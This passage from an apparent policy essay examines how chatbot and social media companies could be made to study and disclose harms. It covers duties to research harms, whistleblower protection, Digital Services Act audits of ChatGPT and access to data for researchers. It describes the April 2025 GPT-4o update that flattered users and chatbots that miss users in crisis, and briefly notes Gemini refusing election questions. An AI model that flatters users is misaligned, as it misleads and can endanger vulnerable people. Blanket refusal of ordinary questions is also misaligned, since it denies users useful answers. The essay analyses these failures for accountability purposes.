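There are signs that real companies reason this way. In September 2025, current and former Meta researchers told Congress that after Haugen's leak the company's lawyers had started screening, editing and sometimes blocking research on children in virtual reality. Meta called this a false narrative built on a few examples and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since 2022. In October, a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers to limit findings about harm to teenagers. Meta described the discussions as routine and said that nobody had deleted any findings.

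The school districts' allegations against Google, TikTok and Snap are less detailed than those against Meta. This may be because those companies behaved better or because they put less in writing.

Companies sometimes research and disclose harms despite the incentive not to. OpenAI published its estimates of user distress two months after the Raines sued it, when it must have expected the plaintiffs to quote them. Ignorance is only a partial defence, because courts in negligence cases also consider what a careful company would have found out. Disclosure can reassure regulators and customers, and some employees will not work for a company that refuses to look for harm. Heavy penalties for what a study contains still discourage research and disclosure, especially when a rival that did no research faces no penalty.

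### A duty to study

A legal duty to study risks would remove the advantage of not looking for them. Since 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to impose such a duty by ordering a manufacturer to study a suspected serious risk after a drug is on sale. The Toxic Substances Control Act has long imposed a weaker duty. A company must promptly tell the Environmental Protection Agency when it obtains information that a chemical presents a substantial risk, but that provision does not require it to do any tests. A similar reporting duty for social media would have covered Project Mercury, but it would also have given Meta another reason not to start the project.

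Even a strict duty to publish results needs enforcement. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post results within about a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), writing in the Lancet, found that sponsors had met the deadline for only 41 percent of the trials checked, and that the government had not yet fined anyone.

A chatbot company could also comply by running a study too small to find anything. Rare harms take tens of thousands of participants to detect, so a trial with 1,000 would almost certainly show no significant difference. A regulator would have to specify the outcome, the minimum size and the deadline before the study began. The expense would be small relative to ChatGPT's revenue, but a start-up with 50,000 users could not do such a study. The duty should therefore depend on a product's size, as the strictest duties in the DSA do.

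### Protection for companies that look

The law could make honest research less legally risky for companies. It already does this for safety improvements. Federal rules of evidence bar plaintiffs from using an improvement made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent, because companies would otherwise hesitate to make improvements. The rules don't give the same protection to a study that leads to the improvement.

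The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives hospitals broader protection. They can send analyses of errors to specialised organisations in confidence, and courts generally cannot order the analyses released. The patient's lawyers can still obtain the medical record. The closest equivalent for chatbots would protect a company's analysis of a user's suicide but let the family obtain the chat records.

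Meta's history shows the risk of such a shield. A company that wanted to bury a finding would label it protected research, and families would lose evidence they have only just begun to obtain. The Los Angeles jurors might never have seen some of the documents that persuaded them. Confidential analysis also helps outsiders less than it helps hospitals, which learn from one another's errors through the organisations that collect reports of them.

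A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. It could cover only studies that a company registered before seeing any data and published in full within a fixed time. Plaintiffs could then be barred from using the mere existence of such a study to obtain punitive damages. Companies that withheld or ignored the results would lose this protection. Meta accepted similar conditions on registration and publication for its 2020 election research, in which academics had the final say over the papers' content. Legislators have little experience with such a rule for consumer products, so it would make sense to try it for a few years before extending it.

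### Whistleblower laws

When a company breaks its duties, an employee is often the only person who knows. Haugen took her documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission as well as to journalists. The commission can protect people who report violations of securities law and award them 10 to 30 percent of any penalties over $1 million. This helps when a company has misled investors, but a researcher whose employer has shelved a study about lonely users may have no securities violation to report, particularly if the company never said anything about the subject.

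Contracts can also keep people quiet. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it and had told them they could lose their vested shares if they refused. OpenAI quickly dropped the practice and released former employees from the terms, but only after Vox had published the documents.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of the most advanced AI developers when they report a danger of catastrophe. It defines catastrophe roughly as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A chatbot that worsened depression in thousands of people would not qualify, because the harm would not come from a single incident. Other California law protects people who report a breach of any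 statute to the authorities, but until a statute requires research on well-being, a company that hides such research may not be breaching one. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, was broader, covering failures to respond to substantial dangers to public health.

Stronger protection for employees who disclose research would probably have brought out studies like Mercury sooner, since several of Meta's employees were uneasy about them at the time. But it can also make executives more secretive, as Meta's researchers say happened after 2021. Employees also can't disclose research that was never done, so the protection would be most useful if companies were required to do studies and if it covered researchers who reported that their company had cancelled a required study, made it too small or dropped an outcome that looked likely to be bad.

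## Risk assessments and independent audits

Employees can reveal only what they happen to see. An independent audit gives outsiders more regular access, because the company must give internal evidence to an outside body that examines whether the company meets stated duties. From January 2027, the Digital Services Act's yearly audits will also cover ChatGPT.

### The yearly cycle under the Digital Services Act

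The cycle of risk assessments and audits starts when a service reaches an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Online platforms and search engines must publish their user numbers every six months. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a service that reaches the threshold as a very large online platform, such as Instagram, or a very large online search engine (VLOSE). The strictest duties apply four months after the company is notified of the designation.

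Under Article 34 of the act, the company must assess the systemic risks from its service and "related systems" at least once a year, including how severe and probable they are. It must also assess them before launching any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, such as changing the service's design or testing its algorithms.

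Under Article 37, the company hires an outside auditor at its own expense. The auditor's conclusion on each duty can be positive, positive with comments or negative. The first audit is due within 16 months of designation, according to EU Reporter. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to explain how it will make them or why it won't. It must publish the risk assessment, the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit, but may remove confidential information.

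Auditors cannot punish companies, but the Commission can demand documents, inspect offices and fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. By the end of August 2026 it had fined X €120 million, the shopping site Temu €200 million and its competitor AliExpress €550 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). It has also begun to challenge features that prolong use, and in July it issued preliminary findings on addictive design at Facebook and Instagram. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that in November the Commission told TikTok to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", a finding TikTok called "fundamentally inaccurate".

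Even on schedule, Temu's case would take 29 months from designation to an approved remedy. The European Commission designated Temu in May 2024 and fined it in May 2026. Temu's 2024 risk assessment had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Temu told Jahangir that it disagreed with the decision (*EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, 2026). It had until August 28 to submit a plan for fixing the problem. A board of national regulators then had a month to give its opinion, and the Commission had another month to decide, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).

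### ChatGPT's designation

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE), a category that had contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. It was the first chatbot to receive its own designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). In October 2025, OpenAI had reported an average of 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, well over twice the threshold for designation, so the Commission took about ten months to act. The average rose to 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026 and, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, to 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

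OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The risks it must assess include harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. It must also publish a repository of its ads and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission will supervise it together with the Irish regulator, because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin.

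If the first audit takes as long as the rules allow, the auditor will finish at the end of December 2027 and the public may not see the report until March 2028. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for about 15 months. OpenAI could therefore release a model on the day the duties begin and replace it before anyone outside the company has read an audit of it.

### Whether ordinary conversation is covered

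The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that answers prompts, "including by searching the web", in a press release that EACCNY republished as *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. But OpenAI's user figures count only people who used search, a company spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv, according to PYMNTS. Flattery, dependence and poor answers in a crisis mostly arise in conversations that need no search. If the DSA covers only search, the audit could miss nearly everything that distinguishes a chatbot from a search engine.

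Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives an example based on Politico's reporting. The DSA should cover a request for the names of candidates in a local election, but may not cover a conversation about which one to vote for.

Whether OpenAI's risk assessment must cover ChatGPT's chat function depends largely on the words "related systems" in Article 34. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system. They work at AWO, a Brussels consultancy, and had suggested the search engine classification three years earlier. They note that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. Snapchat is a less favorable precedent for including the chat function, because the Commission designated its social network but not its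 messaging service. They argue that even on a narrow reading, OpenAI would have to account for how its model selects and presents information.

The way ChatGPT works supports the broader reading. The software determines when to search, and *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites an estimate that it searched for 46 percent of prompts. Under the narrower reading, a conversation about insomnia could therefore move in and out of the DSA's scope from one message to the next. The same model writes answers with and without search, so a reward signal that encourages flattery affects both. An auditor who had to ignore the answers written without search could not assess the model's effect on the user.

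Lorente and Gardhouse would go further and treat ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform, since it stores what users type and lets them publish customised versions of the chatbot. OpenAI would then have to assess both sets of risks. Stan warns that because platform law protects companies from liability for what their users post, applying it to a chatbot could imply that somebody other than OpenAI supplied the answers.

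The Commission announced that it would have the power to investigate ChatGPT and, "where applicable, any related system", but it did not say when a related system would be covered. OpenAI will have to take a position on this in its first risk assessment.

Other chatbots can come under the DSA through a larger service. Microsoft's Copilot is part of Bing, and since January 2026 the Commission has been investigating Grok as part of X. According to a Commission source in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, the Commission would have reached a different conclusion about ChatGPT if OpenAI had built it into a social network. That reasoning should also apply to Meta AI inside Facebook and Instagram. For separate apps such as Claude and Gemini, coverage depends on their own EU user numbers and on whether the Commission regards them as search engines.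 Character.AI had 12 million monthly users worldwide in 2026, so the audit duty would not have applied to it even if all of them had lived in the EU.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

Outside reviews of social media companies began before the DSA. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to carry out the privacy assessments that its 2011 settlement with the FTC required every two years. PwC concluded that Facebook's controls had worked well enough throughout the period from February 2015 to February 2017 to give reasonable assurance that users' information was safe.

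In December 2015, during the period covered by PwC's assessment, Facebook learned from a Guardian article that Cambridge Analytica had acquired its users' data from an app developer. Facebook asked for the data to be deleted but did not tell the affected users. The redacted version of the assessment that became public in 2018 does not mention the incident.

PwC could reach its conclusion because it was checking whether Facebook had certain controls and operated them as Facebook's management had described. Data that had already left Facebook could be misused without any of those controls failing. Such an assessment can be accurate about the controls and still mislead a reader who takes it to mean that nothing serious has gone wrong.

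When the FTC settled with Facebook again in 2019, it tightened the rules by requiring the assessor to gather and test its own evidence instead of relying mainly on management's statements. The FTC also gained the power to approve or remove the assessor. These remedies had been public for three years when the EU adopted the DSA, which requires auditors to test evidence but lets companies choose their auditors.

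### The first two rounds of DSA audits

Auditors reported on 19 services in 2024 and 23 in 2025. In the first round, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). X hired FTI Consulting. The reports ran to many hundreds of pages, and much of the text was repetitive.

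The audit results look much worse when counted by service than by individual duty. Gjorgjiev (2026) reports that every service except Wikipedia received a negative overall opinion in the first round, as did 19 of the 23 in the second. KPMG (2026) found that only 11 percent of opinions on individual duties were negative in the first round and 6 percent in the second. Both can be right because a single failed duty makes the overall opinion negative. If a service had 40 duties and a 6 percent chance of failing each one independently, it would have a 92 percent chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.94⁴⁰). The overall opinion therefore does little to distinguish a company that fails many duties from one that fails a single minor duty.

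The fall from 11 to 6 percent may mean that companies fixed what their auditors criticised, which would be a success. It may also mean that they learned what auditors like to see. KPMG sells these audits, so it has a financial interest in the system.

Auditors have been least useful on the broadest duties. FTI gave X negative opinions on its handling of systemic risk while the Commission was investigating the same subject. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), EY, Deloitte and KPMG had been trying to establish a norm of withholding opinions in such cases, and KPMG acknowledges that Commission investigations limit the overall conclusions. Withholding an opinion avoids contradicting the regulator, but it leaves readers without an independent judgement on the duties that caused most concern. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026)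 examined 19 of the audits and found that auditors also had significant difficulty verifying companies' transparency practices.

Scam advertising on Facebook and Instagram is a test of the cycle of risk assessments and audits. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had neither properly assessed this risk nor done enough about it. The risk had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta had been through at least two outside audits by then. It can still contest the findings. If they stand, they would mean that Meta identified the risk year after year and paid auditors to check its compliance, but left millions of deceptive ads in circulation.

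### Risks that a company leaves out

An auditor who relies on a company's own list of risks may miss the worst one. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X used Grok to undress and sexualise real people, including children, in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual images of children. X had by then built Grok into its social network, but none of its three annual risk reports assessed the chatbot. One of the reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

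Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The Commission's investigation could establish this, and its conclusion would matter for ChatGPT because the term "related system" also determines how much of OpenAI's product the audit covers.

Assessments can also omit information less blatantly. The first round contained little that companies had not already published in their policies and terms of service, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*. OpenAI could write a page, with citations, about sycophancy in AI models generally and leave out how its own last three updates scored on sycophancy. The Temu fine suggests the Commission would not accept this. For a chatbot, specific evidence would include the company's launch tests and its estimates of how many users are in distress.

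The Commission could prevent some omissions by giving every chatbot company a minimum list of risks to assess, including sycophancy, emotional dependence and failures in long conversations. A fixed list goes out of date, and companies may treat anything missing from it as optional. They should also have to explain how they dealt with each serious type of complaint they received that year, whether or not it was on the list.

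Even with a list, the standards would still be vague. Article 35 does not specify how often a chatbot may miss a suicidal user before its safeguards stop being "reasonable". Without a threshold, an auditor tends to check that a procedure exists, as PwC did. A practical solution is for the company to commit in advance to a limit, such as a maximum rate of missed crisis referrals in a named test, which the auditor can then repeat. Regulators would have to reject thresholds that were too lenient, but they could compare companies more easily than they can with general descriptions.

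### Who chooses and pays the auditor

To keep auditors independent, the DSA bars any that sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, limits them to ten years in a row, and prohibits fees that depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and Tech Policy Press notes that many of the accounting firms already had business with the companies they audited.

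According to DSA Observatory, X changed auditors for the second round after FTI's critical report, while every other company kept the auditor it had. X may have had other reasons for switching, such as price, but other auditors will have noticed that the firm hardest on its client lost the work.

A different arrangement worked better in an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected some plants for a new system, in which the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then reduced their emissions.

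The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of payment. Smoke is also easier to measure than the quality of a company's judgement, but the experiment still supports the case for assigning auditors, especially for the parts of a chatbot audit that produce a number someone else can check.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes related proposals for AI companies, which would have to disclose financial ties with their auditors and use standard contract terms so that they could not shop around for a lenient firm. People moving between the AI and auditing industries, in either direction, would have to observe a waiting period. The paper also calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. One possibility is a levy on designated services, but it would need a different basis from the Commission's existing supervisory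 fee. EU law caps that fee at a share of profit, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing.

Independent auditors may be harder to find in AI than in accounting, because few people outside the companies know how to examine a reward signal. Many of the people with this skill have worked at one of the companies or hope to. Strict waiting periods between working for a company and auditing it could leave too few qualified auditors, at least in the first years. The best compromise might be a team of accountants, who would trace decisions, and former AI researchers who hold no shares in the company.

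### What a chatbot audit could examine

Much of what went wrong at social media companies left records, such as test results, launch memos and objections from staff. Chatbot companies keep similar records. The table lists five subjects for an audit and the evidence an auditor would need for each.

| Subject | Evidence from the company | What the auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signals | The weight of each signal in every released model | Whether a higher weight on user approval made the model more sycophantic |
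| Launch decisions | Test results, staff objections and the final decision for every update | How often managers overrode a warning, and why |
| A/B tests | The measures chosen before each test began | Whether any measure could count against a version that users liked |
| Long conversations | Access to test accounts with weeks of history | Whether safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on |
| Crisis responses | A random sample of conversations, with names removed | Whether the chatbot and any alerts worked as the company claims |

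Launch decisions are probably the best place for auditors to start, because a company makes few enough major updates that an auditor can read the file on every one. Suppose testers objected to six updates in a year and managers released all six unchanged. Each decision might have been defensible, but together they would suggest that the objections had no effect. An outsider who tests the finished chatbot cannot discover this pattern.

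Auditing reward signals takes more technical work. An auditor needs to know more than the weight assigned to each signal, because the same weight can have different effects in different models. The auditor could ask the company to train a small version of the model twice, with and without the user-approval signal, and compare how often each version endorses a bad idea. Small models do not always behave like large ones, but the comparison would be better evidence than a written assurance.

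Auditors have to sample a chatbot's crisis responses because nobody can read every conversation. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) discusses the use of sampling in DSA audits. If the chatbot fails in a share *p* of crisis conversations, the chance of finding no failures among *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When an auditor finds none, the highest plausible failure rate, at the usual 95 percent level, is about 3/*n*. Finding no failures in 300 conversations is thus compatible with a failure rate of 1 percent. By OpenAI's 2025 estimate, 1 percent of the users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent would be 12,000 people a week. Finding no failures in 3,000 conversations would lower the limit to 0.1 percent, or 1,200 people a week.

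The auditor also has to sample conversations that the company's software did not flag, since those include the cases it missed. Such cases are rare, so this sample must be much larger. Software would have to do some of this work, because it is faster and because few users want an auditor to read what they wrote during a crisis. Clinicians could then review the conversations that the software could not classify with confidence. Even clinicians disagreed about a quarter of the time when they graded ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI, so an audit should report the range of their judgements along with the average.

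### Audit laws and outside tests

American law requires few such audits. An early version of California's SB 243 would have required regular outside audits of companion chatbots, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. Meta's settlement with the states provides for an auditor, but mainly for its social media protections. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure that included independent audits of chatbots' safety for children, with results going to the state's attorney general.

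The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code generally calls for independent evaluators to test signatories' most capable models, and it requires signatories to consider harmful manipulation among other risks. It focuses on severe, large-scale dangers, so a model could pass even if it is a bad influence on lonely people.

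Outsiders test chatbots without permission. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, asked Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini about the 2024 European and American elections in ten languages. They changed one element of a prompt at a time, such as "EU election" to "US election", to work out what triggered a refusal, and repeated the prompts because a chatbot may answer the same one differently. They found major inconsistencies between languages, so a safeguard that worked in one could be missing in another.

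The companies could not choose these researchers or restrict their questions. Common Sense Media had the same freedom when it found that ChatGPT's alerts often failed to reach parents. Its testers suspected that the alerts depended on an account's history, but they could not confirm it. An auditor with access to the system could have checked this and found out whether OpenAI knew. The two methods work best together because outside tests can show an auditor where to look.

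### The GPT-4o update as a test case

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 reached all of ChatGPT's users within two days, and OpenAI withdrew it within five. A yearly audit would not have caught it in that time, and even a monthly one would probably have fallen outside those five days.

An audit of the launch process a few months earlier could have found both faults that let the update through. An auditor who compared OpenAI's published guidelines with its list of launch tests would have noticed that the company discouraged sycophancy but did not test for it. The auditor could also have asked what happened when hands-on testers disliked a version that did well in A/B tests, and learned that managers decided case by case and could favor the A/B results.

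It is less certain whether a DSA auditor would have asked. If OpenAI had left sycophancy out of its risk assessment, the auditor might have had no reason to raise it. An auditor who checked only whether hands-on testing took place would have recorded a pass, because it did. The audit would have been useful only if it had covered how OpenAI used the results.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI disclosed both faults itself within days, faster than any auditor could have. An audit would still have been useful to examine why OpenAI went back to a version that was also sycophantic, and one could now check whether the company has kept its promise to let behavioural faults block a release.

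The duty to assess risks before launching a critical function comes closer to catching a bad update in time. OpenAI has described five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, so assessing each one would have been manageable. But the company initially decides what counts as critical, and it would probably have regarded the April update as routine. MLex also raises the possibility that the DSA will slow model updates in Europe, which would delay safety improvements as well as mistakes. The Commission could limit the delay by requiring an assessment only when a company changes its reward signals or when its own testers object. The April update met both conditions. But a delay alone would not have helped, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

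## Data access for outside researchers

Outside researchers can look for harms that nobody has asked an auditor to check, but they need data. Social media companies have mostly provided it only for as long as they wanted to.

### What researchers lost on social media

In April 2018, weeks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, Facebook agreed to supply data to academics through Social Science One, an organisation led by Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford. The main dataset, on how people viewed and shared about 38 million links, arrived almost two years later. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that its figures did not match another Facebook report, and in September 2021 Facebook admitted that the data left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not infer. Studies using the data to track how false news spread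 in the United States had therefore missed the people least interested in politics, and some researchers had to redo or abandon years of work.

New York University's Ad Observatory collected its data independently of Facebook, through thousands of volunteers who installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanations of why they saw them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, including those of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy. They lost access to Facebook's ad library and to CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, which interrupted their work on political ads and vaccine misinformation. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy in line with its FTC settlement. The FTC publicly disagreed, writing that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

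Twitter used to let approved academics collect up to ten million posts a month for free. It ended free access in 2023 and charged up to $5,000 a month for one million posts, according to Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *The Accountability Paradox*. The change disrupted Botometer, a tool that estimated whether an account was automated. Reuters reported later that year that researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of the platform.

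Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before the American presidential election. Journalists and election monitors had used it to see which public posts were spreading that day. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, adds view counts, but researchers have to apply for access, and most commercial news organisations cannot get it.

Burnat and Davidson observe that platforms restricted researchers' access within six months of introducing new AI features. This is weak evidence of a connection, since large platforms introduce AI features so often that almost any restriction would fall close to one. Their finding that commercial partners kept extensive access is more telling, because a company concerned only about privacy has little reason to treat a paying customer better than a university.

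The losses still matter for judging new protections. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, asks who will be able to check independently whether the teenage time limits in Meta's settlement work. Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, reports that an expert group co-chaired by Amy Orben spent a year on the wider problem in Britain and concluded that researchers still face significant barriers.

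### How Article 40 works

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal right to data from the largest services. They need a regulator's approval for internal data but not for public data.

A researcher who wants internal data must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the project. Applicants must explain why they need the data to study a systemic risk, or a company's measures against one, and how they will keep the data secure. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reprints the full conditions.

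Researchers apply through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the company has its EU base. The company's regulator always decides. For most large services, and for OpenAI, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. If it approves the application, it orders the company to provide the data by a set date and under specific conditions.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists a wide range of data on what individual users saw and did, how companies target ads and change their moderation systems, and the results of A/B tests. Each company must publish a catalogue of its data, but researchers may request data that the catalogue leaves out.

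A company can object to a request only if it does not have the data or if access would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or its protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative. Commercial interests can justify stricter access conditions but not an automatic refusal. If the regulator rejects the objection, the company can ask for mediation at its own expense, though the regulator may decline to take part.

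| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Regulator decides on the application | 80 working days |
| Company asks for a change | 15 days |
| Regulator decides on the change | 15 days |
| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days |

A company that used every step could make the process last nearly eight months. The regulator can also extend its first deadline if it gives reasons.

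The right to public data is simpler. Researchers at nonprofits qualify without belonging to a university, and no regulator has to approve them first. They must still be independent, disclose their funding, protect the data and take only what they need. The company must then give them access "without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible.

### The first applications and the first fine

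Before the portal opened, the Irish regulator surveyed 116 researchers. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what's next* reports that 103 of them planned to apply within a year and expected to make 602 requests. According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, almost seven months after the opening, and some of these were about AI features.

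One early rejection helps explain the gap. Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague applied on the first day for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of the three had taken part in a pilot project on Article 40. In February 2026 the Irish regulator found that they had failed five of the seven conditions. It did not accept their proof that they worked at universities because the documents were not in one of its official languages.

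In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) mostly blame themselves for their failed application for TikTok data, which fell through without any objection from the company. They had written it like a bid for research funding, but it was a legal procedure that needed their universities' lawyers and security staff. Strict vetting is reasonable for such sensitive data, but a small university may not have the staff to get through it.

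It is unclear how many applications have succeeded. The Irish regulator had not yet ordered any company to provide data when Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* appeared, some time after February 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, AlgorithmWatch itself announced only that it was applying for access. It wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the summary.

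So far the Commission has enforced only the right to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public posts themselves and its application process put needless obstacles in their way. The fine also covered breaches involving X's paid blue checkmarks and ad repository. In October 2025 the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also gave researchers inadequate access to public data, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). AliExpress avoided a ruling on its access rules by making binding commitments.

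### What researchers could ask OpenAI for

From January 2027, vetted researchers could request the A/B test results behind each new version of ChatGPT, the error rates of the software that detects distress, or records of which ads followed which kinds of questions. How much they get will depend on whether the DSA covers conversations that involve no search.

An application in the first week of January should get a decision by about the end of April. If OpenAI used every step of the dispute process, the dispute could last until late August. That would still be earlier than the first public audit, which may not appear until March 2028.

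The A/B tests may be the most valuable of these data. A researcher could use them to find out whether people who got a more flattering version sent more late-night messages three weeks later, without running a new experiment. Past tests could answer some questions that surveys of heavy users cannot, if OpenAI kept the groups separate for long enough and recorded more than clicks and return visits.

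The right to public data will be less useful to researchers at OpenAI than at X. It covers OpenAI's ad repository and the customised versions of ChatGPT that users have published. It is unclear whether it also covers ChatGPT's answers, since anyone can obtain an answer by typing a prompt, but the answer does not exist before then. If the Commission decided that the right covers these answers, OpenAI would find it harder to use its terms of service against researchers who send prompts automatically.

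### Conversations without a public feed

The nearest equivalents to a public feed of chatbot conversations have come about by mistake. In summer 2025, thousands of ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results because users had shared them and ticked a box that made them discoverable. OpenAI soon removed the option. Around the same time, some users of Meta's AI app published intimate questions to its Discover feed, apparently without realising that others could see them. Researchers who used such material in a study would be exploiting people's confusion.

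Character.AI makes many of its characters public, but not users' conversations with them. For *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph (2025) collected 2.1 million of the greetings that characters use to open a chat. At least a quarter of the characters came from existing fiction or fan communities, and the greetings often gave the user less power than the character.

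For *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), Kieserman, Mai and colleagues later collected descriptions of 5.76 million characters and closely analysed 2,468 of them. Many of the romantic characters put the user in a subordinate position, for example as the character's assistant. The researchers, who included McCoy from the Ad Observatory, also reported a character described as a paedophile, which was still online several months later. They had found their first characters through a public index that Character.AI has since discontinued. Even a complete collection of descriptions would show only what creators wanted from their characters, not what the characters wrote to users, including children.

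Even a cautious policy is hard to judge without usage data. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) gives the example of Google, which stopped Gemini from answering questions about elections after researchers found that chatbots often got them wrong. Nobody outside Google could tell how many people had asked such questions, so outside researchers could not weigh the errors avoided against the useful answers lost.

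### Five substitutes for full access

Researchers have found several ways to work without a company's records. The table shows what each can establish.

| Method | Real users? | The product people use? | How common is a problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated transcripts | Yes | Yes | No, because donors choose to take part |
| Volunteered public datasets | Yes | Usually not | Only among those volunteers |
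| Simulated users | No | Sometimes | No |
| Company-run summaries | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company's method is sound |
| Automated tests of the live product | No | Yes | Only for the prompts tested |

Data donation lets researchers study real conversations with the users' consent. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with 553 donated transcripts, 496 from Character.AI and 57 from Replika. The researchers removed conversations that were too short and role play unconnected to the user's own life, which left 98 from Character.AI and 47 from Replika. Software then sorted each user message into one of five types, such as inner distress or a request for help, and each reply into one of seven, such as advice or a follow-up question. The researchers used these labels to estimate how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply.

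Replika usually answered distress with a follow-up question, whereas Character.AI had no dominant response. When users expressed inner distress, Replika was about 22 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to ask a question, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The Character.AI transcripts came from 112 characters whose settings the researchers could not see. The software recognised only about a third of the replies in which a chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere, so the study understates how often chatbots responded in these ways.

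Chu and colleagues also analysed a controlled study in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. Each week, the model became about 8 percentage points less likely to respond to inner distress with a follow-up question, and it set boundaries or referred people elsewhere more often. A single donated conversation could not have revealed this change, so a donation tool should let people share months of history if they wish.

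Volunteered public datasets are larger. For WildChat, researchers offered free access to OpenAI's models through their own website and published a million conversations with users' consent. Researchers can use a public dataset to check one another's work. But people who know strangers may read their messages will probably confide less, and the website had neither ChatGPT's memory nor accounts with years of history.

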